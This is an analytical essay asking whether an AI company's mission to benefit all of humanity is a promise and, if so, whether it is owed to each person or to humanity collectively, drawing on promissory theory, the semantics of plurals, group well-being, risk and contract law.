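# Is a promise to benefit all of humanity owed to each person or to humanity as a whole?

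## What a promise is and who can release it

A promise is an act by which one person, the promisor, takes on a duty to another, the promisee. Most moral duties are not owed to particular people in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts promising with the duty not to harm, which we owe equally to everyone. A promisor owes the promised act only to the people she promised, and only because she chose to promise it.

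Several companies that develop artificial intelligence have said publicly that their work will benefit all of humanity. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, gave its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". The OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit side, states the same mission. OpenAI's Charter, which sets out the principles it follows in pursuing the mission, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If the mission is a promise, it is owed to somebody, and whoever it is owed to can release the company from it. With several billion candidates, it is far from obvious who that is, so it helps to begin with a promise between two people.

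### Claim and release

Ruth promises her neighbour Tom that she will drive him to the airport on Friday morning. Before she promised, she could spend Friday as she liked. Now she has a duty to Tom to drive him, and lawyers and philosophers call the same relation, described from Tom's side, a claim or claim-right. Sreenivasan (2005), in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*, gives the standard definition, which goes back to the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld: X has a claim-right against Y that Y do something if and only if Y has a duty to X to do it.

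On Thursday Tom rings to say that his sister will take him, which ends Ruth's duty. This is called release, or waiver, and Tom needs no good reason for it. Nobody else could have released Ruth, even if everyone else on the street had voted to. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that thoughtful people would commonly admit that the obligation "is relative to the promisee, and may be annulled by him".

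Ruth cannot release herself either. An old argument for this comes from Thomas Hobbes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who held that whoever can bind can also release, so a man bound only to himself is not bound at all. Some recent philosophers defend promises to oneself against him. But if a promisor could cancel a promise to someone else whenever she liked, that person could not count on it.

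Release is easy to confuse with other ways a promisor can end up not doing what she said. Suppose Tom never rings, and at six on Friday morning Ruth's son is badly hurt. She rightly stays with her son. Tom has not released her, but stronger reasons have overridden his claim, and the usual view is that she still owes him a call, an explanation and perhaps his taxi fare. It is hard to say in general how strong the reasons must be. Sidgwick held that a promise to do something immoral does not bind, because the earlier duty not to do it comes first. He also thought that a promise can change what someone ought to do. For example, a man who has promised all he can spare to an undeserving friend ought not to give it to a deserving hospital, though without the promise he might have had to prefer the hospital. Sidgwick admitted that the line between such cases is somewhat obscure in practice.

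People should be wary of override because it needs nobody's consent, and the promisor is usually the first to judge whether the reasons for breaking the promise are strong enough. A company that breaks a promise for the sake of some greater good may be justified, but that doesn't mean anyone released it from the promise.

If snow closes the airport road, Ruth cannot keep her promise, but she has done no wrong unless she made it impossible herself. Had she sold the car on Thursday, Tom could fairly complain. A promise can also expire. If the airline cancels the flight, Ruth has nothing left to do, because she promised to get Tom to that flight. A mission with no date will not expire just because time passes.

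Release has to come before a promise is broken, so forgiving someone afterwards does not release them. If Ruth forgets to do what she promised Tom for Friday, he can tell her on Saturday not to worry about it. Sreenivasan sets out the three powers that, on H. L. A. Hart's analysis, make up full control over another person's duty: to waive the duty, to enforce it after a breach, and to waive the compensation owed for the breach. Release is the first of these. On Saturday Tom can still waive compensation and stop being angry, but he cannot undo the breach. Similarly, if the public doesn't mind that a company has broken its promise, it has at most forgiven the company.

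Someone can hold a claim without being able to release it. In Sreenivasan's example, a man in a coma still has a claim that others not steal from him, though he can't waive anything. Sreenivasan counts this against the Will theory, which says that to hold a claim just is to have some control over the other person's duty. So although only the promisee can release a promisor, the promisee may be unable to do so. This matters more for humanity than for Tom, because humanity includes infants, who can't waive claims either.

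### Why promises bind, and whether the promisee must hear them

David Hume found it mysterious that a person could create a duty just by willing one, and compared the idea to transubstantiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts modern explanations of how promises create duties into four groups. They matter here mostly because of what they require of the promisee, since few of the people to whom a company might have made a promise heard it.

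On one view, people have a normative power to bind themselves by communicating the intention to do so, and they have it because it is valuable to have. Joseph Raz gave the best-known version, which Ronquist quotes in *‘Trust me’*. Raz holds that someone who communicates an intention to take on an obligation by that very act, and to give the addressee a right to performance, ought to perform unless the addressee releases her. The promisor must therefore communicate with an addressee, but the addressee need not reply. Other writers explain the value of this power differently. David Owens appeals to our interest in having authority over what other people do, and Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, appeals to the role of promises in close human relations.

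Conventionalists hold that promising is a social practice with rules, and that a promise is a move within it, much as a home run is a move in baseball. For John Rawls, someone who uses the practice and then breaks her promise free-rides on everyone who keeps it going. On this view, what the promisee must do depends on the rules. Rawls states the central rule as requiring anyone who says the words "in the appropriate circumstances" to perform, but he says little about what those circumstances are. A convention could in principle allow promises to people who have not heard them, though that leaves open whether ours does.

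The standard objection is that free-riding seems to wrong everyone in the practice equally, whereas Ruth's failure wrongs Tom in particular. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) offers a conventionalist reply: a promisor who breaks her word treats the promisee as though he had no valid claim, and so as undeserving of the equal treatment the rules of the practice specify. Some such reply has to work, because otherwise every broken promise wrongs everyone in the practice, and a promise owed to all of humanity is no different from any other.

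Expectation theorists base promissory obligation on what the promisee expects. On T. M. Scanlon's account, a promisor deliberately leads someone to expect an act, knowing that the person wants to be assured of it, and wrongs that person by letting them down. His principle requires the promisee to know what the promisor intends and believes, so a promise cannot be owed to someone who has never heard of it. Margaret Gilbert's account is at least as demanding. For her, a promise is a joint commitment that promisor and promisee make by openly expressing their readiness to each other, so the promisee has to accept. She also holds, unusually, that the parties must all agree to a release, which matters for promises owed jointly. Stephen Darwall requires slightly less. He compares a promise to a gift, which the recipient must accept or at least not refuse.

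The usual reason for requiring acceptance is that nobody should have a promise forced on him. But Tom can release Ruth from a promise he does not want, and that protects him well enough without a rule of acceptance. Tom can do this because he was there when Ruth made the promise, but a person who does not know that a promise exists cannot release anyone from it.

Philosophers have also tried to explain how promises can be made to people who are absent, very young or dead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several attempts. Nick Leonard argues that we owe fidelity to small children we have made promises to, even though they form no expectations and share no commitments. Hallie Liberto argues that the promisee's part can have a "backward reach", so someone who was absent or not yet specified can supply it after the obligation is already in place. That would suit a promise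 to humanity fairly well. Albrecht proposes that the promisor can accept on the promisee's behalf, as parents do when they promise a young child a good education, but only if the promisor is already responsible for the promisee in some way. A company would have to show that it was already responsible for all of humanity in some way before it could accept its own promise for us.

### The promisee and the beneficiary

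A dying man asks his friend to look after his young daughter, and the friend promises. The father is the promisee. The daughter is the beneficiary, meaning someone who gains if the friend keeps the promise, whether or not he owes it to her. While the father lives, he can release the friend, perhaps because an aunt has offered to take the girl. The daughter has far more at stake, but on the ordinary view of promising she cannot release the friend, because he did not promise her anything. When she is grown she can turn down his help, which may leave him with nothing to do, but that is different from ending a duty he owed to her father.

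Once the father dies, nobody is left who can release the friend. Sidgwick called the dead or inaccessible promisee an exceptional case whose solution "presents some difficulty". Expectation theorists have particular trouble with it, because nobody can disappoint a dead man. Most people would still think badly of a friend who then abandoned the child.

Some philosophers would give the daughter a claim of her own, because on the Interest theory, the rival of the Will theory, a duty is owed to the person it is meant to benefit. Sreenivasan tests this with a case in which you promise your brother to pay your sister £100, which she will spend on a present for her child. Your brother has a claim. If benefit is enough for a claim, your sister has one too, and so, it seems, does her child, but surely the child has no claim. Matthew Kramer tries to exclude the child by asking whose loss is enough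 to prove that you broke your duty. Your sister's loss is enough, since you did not pay her, but the child's is not, since the child could miss out on the present even if you had paid. Sreenivasan then asks how your brother, the person you promised, could have a claim on that test.

The same problem arises in contract law. Williston reasoned in *The Law Of Contracts*, an older American treatise, that if a sole beneficiary has a direct right of his own, nobody should extinguish it without his consent. He thought it was an open question whether the right arises when the parties make the promise, when the beneficiary learns of it, or when he assents. So a beneficiary may come to hold a claim, but standing to gain from the promise is not enough to give him one.

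OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as the beneficiary, but it does not follow that humanity is the promisee. The company could in principle have made its promise to, say, its early donors. Everyone else would then be like the daughter, who stands to benefit from a promise made to someone else.

### Whether a mission statement is a promise at all

From here on, we assume that a statement like OpenAI's is a promise, though there is good reason to doubt it.

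A mission to benefit all of humanity is on its face a statement of purpose, and it may not be a promise at all. Ronquist notes that communicating an intention, even willingly and in order to assure someone, does not amount to promising. If Ruth tells Tom that she is planning to drive to the airport on Friday and would gladly take him, and then changes her plans, he might be annoyed, but she has not broken her word. OpenAI's Charter contains both kinds of language. The company writes that it "will attempt" to build safe and beneficial AGI, which suggests an aim, but a sentence later it writes "we commit" to a set of principles, which suggests a promise.

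OpenAI has also reworded its mission, an earlier version of which spoke of AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, written for Mint by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, reports that the word is missing from the mission in the company's tax filing for 2024. Gioino (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, tied the change to OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company. People can revise their aims without anyone's permission, but a company that thought of its mission as a promise would have needed someone to release it before it dropped part of what it had promised. The change is therefore some evidence that OpenAI regards the words as its own to change. It is weak evidence about whether the words are a promise, since a promisor's later conduct does not settle whether she made one.

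Then there is the audience. Most people have never read OpenAI's mission, and hardly anyone has accepted it in any sense Gilbert would recognise.

If the statement is only an aim, it can hardly be a promise on Raz's account, which depends entirely on the intention to bind oneself. This matters less on Scanlon's account, where deliberately assuring someone who wants to be assured can be enough. But Scanlon's is one of the accounts that rule out a promise to people who never heard of it. Together, the two doubts leave rather little support for the idea of a promise to every living person, unless something like Liberto's backward reach can work for billions of people at once. A promise to the much smaller group who read the words, wanted the assurance and got it is easier to defend.

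If the doubt is right, nobody holds a claim under the mission, so there is nothing to release and the company can change its aim without wronging any promisee. It would still have other duties. Liberman (2020) points out that we are morally obligated not to mislead people, and not to let them rely on us to their detriment and then fail to follow through. An engineer who turned down better pay because she believed in the mission could complain on that ground, but a farmer who has never heard of the company could not. OpenAI's business also has legal duties because it is now a public benefit corporation, which, as Mint explains, must consider interests beyond its shareholders', though its board decides how to weigh them.

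Another possibility is that the commitment is binding but owed to nobody. Kyle Fruh, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that an oath can bind the person who swears it in this way. If a company's mission were like that, the company would be bound, but there would be no promisee, so nobody, not even all of humanity together, could release it.

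## Two ambiguities: who must benefit, and who holds the promise

If OpenAI's mission is a promise, asking whether the company owes it to each person or to humanity as a whole combines two questions. The first is whether every person must gain for the company to keep its word, or whether it is enough that humanity gains taken together. The second is who holds the claim, and so who can release the company. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, because a promise that each person will benefit need not be a promise to each person. The simplest way to separate the two questions is to start with the grammar of sentences about groups.

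### Laughing, gathering and having a beer

Linguists call a predicate distributive if it applies to each member of a group, and collective if it applies only to the members together. In "the girls laughed", the predicate is distributive, because each girl laughed. In "the girls gathered in the garden", it is collective, because gathering takes several people. "The girls had a beer" can mean either that each girl had her own or that they shared one. Winter and Scha (2014), in *Plurals*, give "the girls weigh 50kg" as another example that can be read both ways, and think that most predicates are mixed in one way or another.

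The usual explanation of the beer sentence comes from the linguists Godehard Link and Craige Roberts, who proposed in 1987 that such sentences can contain a silent "each". With the silent word, the sentence means that every girl had a beer, and without it, "had a beer" applies to the girls as a group, who shared one. Remko Scha had earlier explained distributive sentences without any silent word. On his account, we understand "the children laughed" as being about individual children because we know that laughing takes lungs, which children have and groups don't. De Vries (2017), in *Two kinds of distributivity*, argues that we need both explanations.

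A collective predicate can still have consequences for individuals. If the children gathered in the garden, then each child was in the garden, although no child could gather alone. When we read "benefit" collectively, it may not imply even this much about each person, because a village can grow richer overall while nothing changes for half the people in it.

The ambiguity seems to lie in the predicate "benefit" rather than in the name "humanity". One argument for this uses a sentence discussed in *Mass Nouns and Plurals* (Lasersohn 2011), "John and Mary met in a bar and had a beer". The sentence names John and Mary only once, but we naturally read it as saying that they met together and drank separately. By the same reasoning, we could know exactly who belongs to humanity and still not know what it takes to benefit humanity.

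Lasersohn has an argument against treating "benefit" here as merely loose, with a single meaning that covers both cases. Such a meaning would let a company keep its promise in whichever way was cheaper. Suppose John and Mary each earned exactly $5,000. We can truly say that they earned exactly $5,000 and that they earned exactly $10,000. If "they earned exactly" had only one meaning here, two different amounts would each be the exact amount they earned. So there must be two meanings, and a promisor who uses a sentence of this kind has either promised one of two things or failed to make clear which.

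There are also readings in between. "The shoes cost $50" usually gives the price of a pair, not of one shoe or of all the shoes in the shop. Similarly, someone could take a promise to benefit humanity as a promise to benefit each country. This is a distributive reading with countries in place of people, and a country can benefit while many of its citizens do not.

OpenAI's Charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Let H be all the people there are, and let B(x) mean that AGI benefits x. The two main readings are then:

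- Distributive: every person benefits from AGI. For every x in H, B(x).
- Collective: humanity, taken together, benefits from AGI. B(H).

### What "all" and "humanity" do to the sentence

Without "all", plural nouns leave room for exceptions. In an example from Spector, someone whose job is to let fresh air into a building can truly say that she opened the windows, even if she missed two or three. Križ, in *Musings on Homogeneity and Non-Maximality*, adds that sometimes neither such a sentence nor its negation is true. If John read half of the books, it isn't true that he read the books, and it isn't true that he didn't read them.

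"All" removes this slack. Mendia's *Interpreting quantifiers in subject position* builds on an analysis by Christine Brisson in which "all" signals that no member of the group may be left out. Sometimes "all" also removes one reading of a sentence. "The students voted in favour of the proposal" can mean that the student body passed it, but "the students all voted in favour" can only mean that each student cast a vote in favour. But "all the students built a raft" may still be about a single raft. Mendia finds that when "all" removes a reading, it is always the collective one.

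According to a generalisation by the linguist Alissa Taub, "all" rules out the collective reading with states, such as being numerous, and with momentary changes, such as electing a president. It allows that reading with activities and with processes that lead to a result, such as building a raft. This does not settle how to read "benefit all of humanity", because a benefit may be a lasting state or something that a long process brings about.

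If OpenAI's mission were to benefit all people, the distributive reading would be hard to avoid. But "humanity" is a singular noun, like "class" or "committee". "The children are hiding somewhere" can be true if each child has found a different hiding place, whereas "the class is hiding somewhere" is true only if they are all hiding in the same place. De Vries explains this by treating a class as a single thing, so that the silent "each" can't apply to its members. Moltmann (2014), in *Plural Reference and Reference to a Plurality*, describes a similar contrast when the noun is the object of a verb, as "humanity" is in the mission. A teacher who has evaluated the students may have done so one by one, but a teacher who has evaluated the class has evaluated it as a unit. So "AGI benefits humanity", without "all of", leans towards the collective reading.

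Even if humanity is just the people who make it up, we can't conclude that a promise to benefit humanity is a promise to benefit each of them. Nicolas and Payton, in *Collective Nouns and the Distribution Problem*, think that a collection is just the things that make it up, and that a pair of people is just the two people. Yet they agree that "the pair lifted the piano" can only mean that the two lifted it together.

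The words "all of" favor the distributive reading instead. Moltmann observes that adding "whole" to a singular noun restores this reading, so a teacher who has evaluated the whole class may have evaluated the students one by one. Her examples are about "whole", but "all of" seems to work similarly. Paille distinguishes properties like "blue" from properties like "square". A flag is blue because its parts are blue, whereas a square is square because of its overall shape. We can say that all of the square is blue, but it makes little sense to say that all of the square is square. Since it makes sense to say that AGI benefits all of humanity, "benefits" looks more like "blue", which is true of a thing through its parts.

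This favours the distributive reading, but only moderately. The parts of humanity could be countries or generations rather than individual people. We also say that all of France mourned a singer without meaning that every household did. The grammar of the phrase is therefore not enough to hold a company to benefiting every human being.

### A village of a hundred people

Suppose a company promises to benefit all of a village of 100 people. We measure each villager's gain or loss in units of well-being, compared with what they would have had if the company had done nothing. There are three possible outcomes.

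| Outcome | What happens | Total | Average | Does every villager benefit? | Does the village benefit in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone gains 1 | 100 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 99 people gain 10 and one loses 50 | 940 | 9.4 | No | Yes |
| C | 50 people gain 30 and 50 gain nothing | 1,500 | 15 | No | Yes |

If the promise is distributive, the company keeps it only in A, which has by far the smallest total. If the promise is collective and we judge it by the total, the company keeps it in all three and does best in C.

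B and C break the distributive promise in different ways. In B, one villager, Ida, ends up much worse off than if the company had never come. In C, nobody is worse off, but half the village gets nothing. A company that had promised only to harm nobody, rather than to benefit everyone, would keep its word in C but not in B.

If the company had promised to benefit "the villagers", it could at least try to argue in B that 99 out of 100 is close enough. But the looseness that Križ describes is for exceptions that don't matter very much, and a loss of 50 matters a great deal to Ida. C is closer to the case of the half-read books, since it seems wrong to say either that the company benefited the villagers or that it didn't. But the company promised to benefit all the village, which makes both excuses harder to accept.

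Instead of aiming at A, a company with a distributive promise could aim for a large total and then make sure that everyone shares in it. In B, if the 99 winners each gave Ida 0.6, she would receive 59.4, and everyone in the village would end up with a gain of 9.4. In C, if the 50 winners each gave 15 to a different person who got nothing, everyone would gain 15. This works as long as the gains and losses are things like money, which people can pass on to each other. If Ida lost her sight, perhaps no payment would leave her better off.

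The collective promise is less definite than it looks in the table, because there are several views about what it means for a group to benefit. The simplest is that a group benefits when the total well-being of its members rises. Another is that it benefits when their average well-being rises. While the village has 100 people, the two measures rise and fall together, since the average is the total divided by 100. When the population changes, they can move in opposite directions. Suppose each of the 100 villagers has a well-being of 20, and the company's new factory draws in 100 newcomers who each have a well-being of 5. The total rises from 2,000 to 2,500, while the average falls from 20 to 12.5. The village has benefited by the first measure but not by the second, even though none of the original villagers has lost anything.

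Neither measure is very satisfying. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, discusses objections to both from the philosopher Ben Bradley. If we go by totals, a huge population of people whose lives are barely good can count as better off than a billion people who are thriving. If we go by averages, a group made up of 99 unhappy people and one extremely well-off man, George, can count as better off than 100 people who are all doing moderately well. Suppose George lives in the village, and he gains 1,000 while everyone else loses 5. The total goes up by 505 and the average by 5.05, so on either measure the company has kept its collective promise, though 99 of the 100 villagers are worse off.

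Bradley nevertheless settles on the average as the most plausible view. Wiland thinks Bradley has left out some options, since a group's well-being might depend only partly on how its members are doing, or not at all. For example, a business might do well or badly according to its profits and market share, whatever happens to the people in it. Biologists and conservationists face a similar choice when they talk about what is good for a species. Rice (2025), in *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species*, distinguishes the survival and functioning of a species from the aggregate welfare of its animals. He defends a third idea, the common good of the species, which is what benefits the animals collectively as members of the species.

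If benefiting the village means helping it to survive, we can't tell from the figures for A, B and C whether the company has kept its promise. If the village was never in danger, the company may not have benefited it in any of the three. Now suppose the company pays each villager to move to a different city, and every one of them is happier there. Each villager has gained, so the company has kept a distributive promise, but the village no longer exists. So a company can keep either kind of promise, distributive or collective, while breaking the other.

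Some groups may also be unable to benefit at all. Wiland gives the example of people waiting outside a Walmart for it to open. Each of them could be better or worse off, but it is odd to think that the crowd itself could be. Some philosophers would say the same of every group, because they think only a conscious being can have well-being. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* defends the view that groups can have well-being against this objection. Humanity has no profits or market share, and in some ways it is more like the crowd than like a business. If it can't benefit in its own right, then "AGI benefits humanity" has to be about people, just as "the committee laughed" has to be about its members. The collective reading could then only be shorthand for something like the total or average benefit to people.

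### Benefit before and after the event

So far we have assumed that everyone knows what the company's work will lead to. Now suppose the company brings a new technology to the village, and each villager gains 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 100 with probability 0.01. Each villager's expected gain is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.

If we judge the benefit by what people can expect beforehand, the company has kept its promise on both readings, because every villager has a good prospect and the expected total is 890. If we judge by what actually happens, whether it has kept its promise depends on how the villagers' risks are connected.

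The villagers' risks might be independent, like the side effects of a medicine, so that one person's loss doesn't affect anyone else's chance of losing. On average, one of the hundred villagers will lose. The probability that nobody loses is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. If k villagers lose, the total is 10 × (100 − k) − 100 × k = 1,000 − 110k. This is positive if nine or fewer people lose, and the probability that ten or more lose is less than one in ten million.

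Or the villagers might all share one risk, such as a dam above the village that could burst. Then with probability 0.99 everyone gains 10, and with probability 0.01 everyone loses 100, for a total of −10,000.

| | Before the event | After the event, separate risks | After the event, one shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every villager benefits | Yes, each expects 8.9 | Probability about 0.37 | Probability 0.99 |
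| The village benefits in total | Yes, the expected total is 890 | Probability above 0.9999999 | Probability 0.99 |

Before the event, neither the separate risks nor the shared one is better. Judged by the outcome, the shared risk gives the company a much better chance of keeping a distributive promise and a worse chance of keeping a collective one. This is uncomfortable, because a company that cared only about its chance of keeping a promise to benefit each person would prefer a technology that ruins either everyone or nobody. With eight billion people, the difference in that chance is very large. If each person ran a separate risk of one in a hundred, about 80 million people would lose, and the probability that nobody did would be practically zero.

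Compensation makes the result less strange. If the risks are separate and one villager loses, the others can pay her enough that all 100 end up with 8.9. This kind of insurance works whenever no more than nine people lose. If the dam bursts, nobody has anything left to pay with. So when people can compensate each other, separate risks are better on both readings. When the loss is death, compensation is impossible, and a company that wants to keep its promise to every person still has reason to prefer the shared risk.

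Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, make a serious argument against judging by expectations. They consider choices where one option has a somewhat higher expected value for each person but leaves the people who end up worst off substantially worse off, and they argue that we should not always prefer that option. Their real-life example is a decision about mammograms that a United States task force on preventive medicine faced in 2009. They think we should ask what we would choose if we knew how things would turn out. When the risks are separate, we don't know who will lose, but the odds are nearly two to one that somebody will. With full information we would see a particular person, perhaps Ida, for whom the technology is a loss of 100. When everyone shares one risk, nobody loses while others gain, so this worry about the worst off doesn't arise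 in the same way.

People may still reasonably fear the shared risk more, because it could destroy the village. Fleurbaey (2006) also defends judging after the event in *Assessing risky social decisions*. He discusses the preference for avoiding catastrophes as a related issue, and asks how the fairness of people's chances beforehand could still matter.

Anyone who does judge before the event has to decide which earlier moment counts. *Assessing risky social situations* describes the problem for people who care about equal chances. If two people both want a prize, tossing a coin for it seems fair. But once the coin has landed, their chances are no longer equal, which seems to be a reason to toss it again, and to keep on tossing. One answer is that we can take the past into account, and that it is enough for them to have had equal chances once.

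The company in the village may face something similar. Halfway through the project, a test shows that Ida will be the one to lose. Her expected gain drops from 8.9 to −100, and if the company carries on, it can no longer say it offers every villager a good prospect. It could reply that her prospect was good on the day the project started, and that it promised nothing more. But if only the prospects on that day count, the company has little reason to find out who will lose, while if the prospects must stay good throughout, it has a reason not to find out, because identifying that person would put it in breach.

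Whether someone has kept an everyday promise usually depends on what happens. Ruth doesn't keep her promise to Tom by giving him a 99 per cent chance of getting to the airport. "Benefit" seems to work the same way. A villager who lost 100 would hardly agree that the technology had benefited her because the odds had been in her favour.

Yet if the mission means that each person must actually end up better off, it is almost impossible to keep, because almost any large change leaves somebody worse off. A charitable listener might conclude that the company must have meant something weaker, such as good prospects for everyone or a benefit to humanity in total, while a less charitable one might conclude that it promised more than it can deliver, as people often do. The company could have avoided this difficulty by saying which it meant.

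### Who holds the promise

So far, this report has discussed what must happen for the company to keep its promise. The phrase "AGI benefits all of humanity" identifies who is meant to benefit, but not to whom the promise is made.

Adding a promisee raises the same ambiguity about who holds the promise. "The company promised the villagers a dam" is like "the girls had a beer". The company may have made a separate promise to each villager, in which case it owes the dam to them severally and each holds her own claim. It may instead have made a single promise to all the villagers together, in which case it owes the dam to them jointly and they share one claim, with no separate body involved. Or it may have made the promise to the village, in which case it owes the dam to the village as one body, which can act only through a representative such as a council.

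The difference between the villagers jointly and the village as a body matters because the same people can make up more than one body. If the same five villagers sit on the flood committee and the festival committee, a promise to the flood committee isn't a promise to the festival committee. De Vries notes that groups can have identities, purposes and histories of their own, and that a committee of two old women need not be an old committee. Nicolas and Payton, who think that a group just is its members, would have to explain the difference differently, perhaps by whether anyone has the authority to speak for the members.

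Any of the three holders can hold either kind of promise. In the table, the distributive promise is to give each villager water, and the collective promise is to save the village from flood.

| | Owed severally | Owed jointly | Owed to the village as a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive content: each villager gets water | The company goes from door to door and promises each villager water at her own house. | At an open meeting, the company makes the hundred villagers one promise that every house will have water. | The company promises the village council that it will give each villager water. |
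| Collective content: the village escapes the flood | The company writes to each villager and promises her that it will save the village. | At an open meeting, the company makes the hundred villagers one promise that it will save the village. | The company promises the village council that it will save the village. |

Suppose the company has to build a dam to save the village, and the dam will flood Ida's only field. The other 99 villagers gain 10 and Ida loses 50, so this is outcome B. The company has saved the village but has not benefited everyone in it.

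The promise to the council that each villager will have water is distributive in content, since the company breaks it if it leaves out even one house. But the company made the promise to the council, which accepted it on the village's behalf. If the company leaves out Ida's house, the village has a claim against it, and the council can insist on the claim or give it up. Ida is only a beneficiary, like the dying man's daughter. Similarly, councils often pay companies to collect the rubbish from every house, and the householders are not usually parties to the contract.

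The promise to each villager to save the village from flood is the opposite case. Its content is collective, but the company owes it to a hundred people separately, so abandoning the dam would break a hundred promises. Building the dam is an indivisible performance, something the company can't do for one villager without doing it for all. One performance can satisfy any number of claims, so its indivisibility doesn't show that there is only one promise. A ferry company, for example, fulfils what it owes to each ticket holder by making a single crossing.

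So the content of a promise doesn't settle who holds it, though it may be some evidence. If a promise needs the promisee's acceptance, as Gilbert and Darwall think, it is hard to see why Ida would accept the promise of a dam that would flood her field. A company that promises only a collective benefit is therefore less likely to owe that promise to each person individually. A promise to benefit every person is weaker evidence than it seems that each person holds it, because organisations often arrange benefits for each of their members. If OpenAI did promise that every person will benefit, it could still owe that promise to a single body, provided one exists that can hold it.

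Even when a company owes its promise to each person, we need to know what each person can claim. When the company goes from door to door, it might promise Ida water at her own house or water at every house in the village. Suppose it then connects every house except her neighbour Karl's. If it promised each villager only their own supply, it has wronged only Karl, but if it promised each of them water for every house, it has also broken its promise to Ida, even though her own tap works.

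## A promise owed to each person separately

Suppose the company promises each villager only water at her own house. Karl can release the company from supplying him without changing Ida's claim. When a company owes a promise severally, each person has her own claim and can release only that one.

Contract lawyers have long recognized promises owed to each person separately. In an example from *The Law Of Contracts*, a client hires two lawyers and promises them "severally" that he will pay each $5,000 if he wins. If he dismisses one and keeps the other, the dismissed lawyer can sue him on his own. If one dies, his rights pass to his own representatives, and the surviving lawyer gets no control over them. According to the same treatise, whether a promise to two or more people is joint or several depends on the nature of their interest, the wording, and whether they gave something for the promise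 together or separately. Most people have given OpenAI nothing in return for its mission, so the last test doesn't help much with a promise to humanity.

If 99 of the 100 villagers release the company, it still owes Ida everything it promised her. The New York Court of Appeals (1930) decided a similar dispute in *172 N.E. 455*. Covenants from 1923 restricted a tract of 128 lots in the village of Snyder to single-family houses for twenty years. A Lutheran church wanted to build there and asked the lot owners to agree. All signed except Philip Sahlem, who lived opposite the site. He belonged to the same denomination, but he had bought his lots for a home and did not want crowds and car horns across the road.

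The lower courts agreed that the covenants were still valid, but they would have let the church build and left Sahlem to sue for damages, because his loss would be "slight and inconsequential" compared with the church's. The Court of Appeals reversed, with one judge dissenting. It held that Sahlem's neighbours could give up their own rights but not his: "The choice is for him only." A covenant that passes with the land isn't quite a promise to a person, but the court treated consent just as a several promise requires. Likewise, a vote of 99 to 1 in Ida's village would not remove her claim unless the majority had some authority over her, which would need a separate argument.

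### When the company can't help one person alone

How much a single refusal matters depends on what the company promised. Suppose it promised each villager a dividend of £100. Trans-Lex's *Plurality of creditors*, a commentary on principles of commercial law, says that the debtor in such a case has a separate liability to each creditor, in equal shares unless the contract or the law provides otherwise. Each villager who releases the company therefore saves it £100. Now suppose it promised each villager to save the village from flood, and that the dam will cost £10,000. If one villager refuses to release the company, it still has to build the whole dam, even if all the others release it.

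| Villagers who have released the company | What it still owes if it promised dividends | What it still owes if it promised to stop the flood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10,000 | The whole dam |
| 50 | £5,000 | The whole dam |
| 99 | £100 | The whole dam |
| 100 | Nothing | Nothing |

Each villager who releases the company from its promise leaves it with one less dividend to pay, but it owes the entire dam until every villager has released it. Preventing a global catastrophe is like building the dam. A company cannot protect one person in Peru from a global pandemic without protecting everyone else, so if she alone refuses to release it, the company must still do everything it had to do before anyone released it.

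The result is much the same under European legal codes when what is owed can't be divided. Under the German Civil Code, each creditor can demand performance only for all of them, and a fact that concerns one creditor doesn't affect the others. Under the French Civil Code, each creditor can demand the whole, but none, acting alone, can dispose of the claim or accept money instead of what is owed.

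Meier (2012), in *Plurality of Creditors*, describes a compromise that some legal systems have tried. If one creditor releases the debtor, another can still demand performance, but she must pay the debtor the value of the share that the first gave up. In the village, Ida could then insist on her £10,000 dam only by paying £9,900 towards it. Meier reports that this compromise has proved largely impracticable, which leaves only the rule that one creditor's release does not affect the others' claims. She is writing about creditors who share a claim, and the conclusion should hold all the more when each creditor has her own claim.

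The New York Appellate Digest also reports an ordinary, small-scale example in *Restrictive Covenant Was Part of a Common Development Scheme*. A covenant reserved a parcel of land as open space for everyone in a subdivision. The court held that the property owners could enforce it, even though the land could not be kept open for one owner and built on for the rest.

A benefit that the company could easily give to people one at a time can be like the dam. If the company promised Ida that every house would have water, Karl's release ends only what it owes Karl. It still owes Ida a connection to Karl's house, although he is free to leave the tap shut. So if OpenAI has promised each person that AGI will benefit all of humanity, and not just her, it must still benefit everyone as long as one person refuses to release it, even if the benefit is a cash payment.

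The 99 people who no longer want the dam gave up their claim to have it built when they released the company, but releasing the company did not give them a right to stop it from building. They may therefore have to live beside a dam they don't want, which may seem strange. If the dam would flood their orchards, that might be a good reason to override Ida's claim.

### Eight billion answers

UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking* (2024) put the world's population at nearly 8.2 billion in mid-2024. Two figures for July 2026 differ too little to matter much here. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the UN projection as 8.30 billion, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion.

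Suppose that a company asks all N = 8.2 billion people to release it, that everyone understands the question, and that each person refuses with probability p = one in a billion, independently of everyone else. Then:

- The expected number of refusals is N × p = 8.2.
- The probability that nobody refuses is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−8.2), or about 0.03 per cent.

With 8.3 billion people, the second figure falls to 0.025 per cent. For the company to have an even chance of getting everyone's release, each person's probability of refusing would have to be about one in 12 billion. In Snyder, one of at most 127 owners refused. If one person in a hundred refused worldwide, there would be more than 80 million refusals.

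The calculation treats everyone as equally likely to refuse. In fact people differ, but if the average chance of refusal stays at one in a billion, their differences only make a unanimous release less likely.

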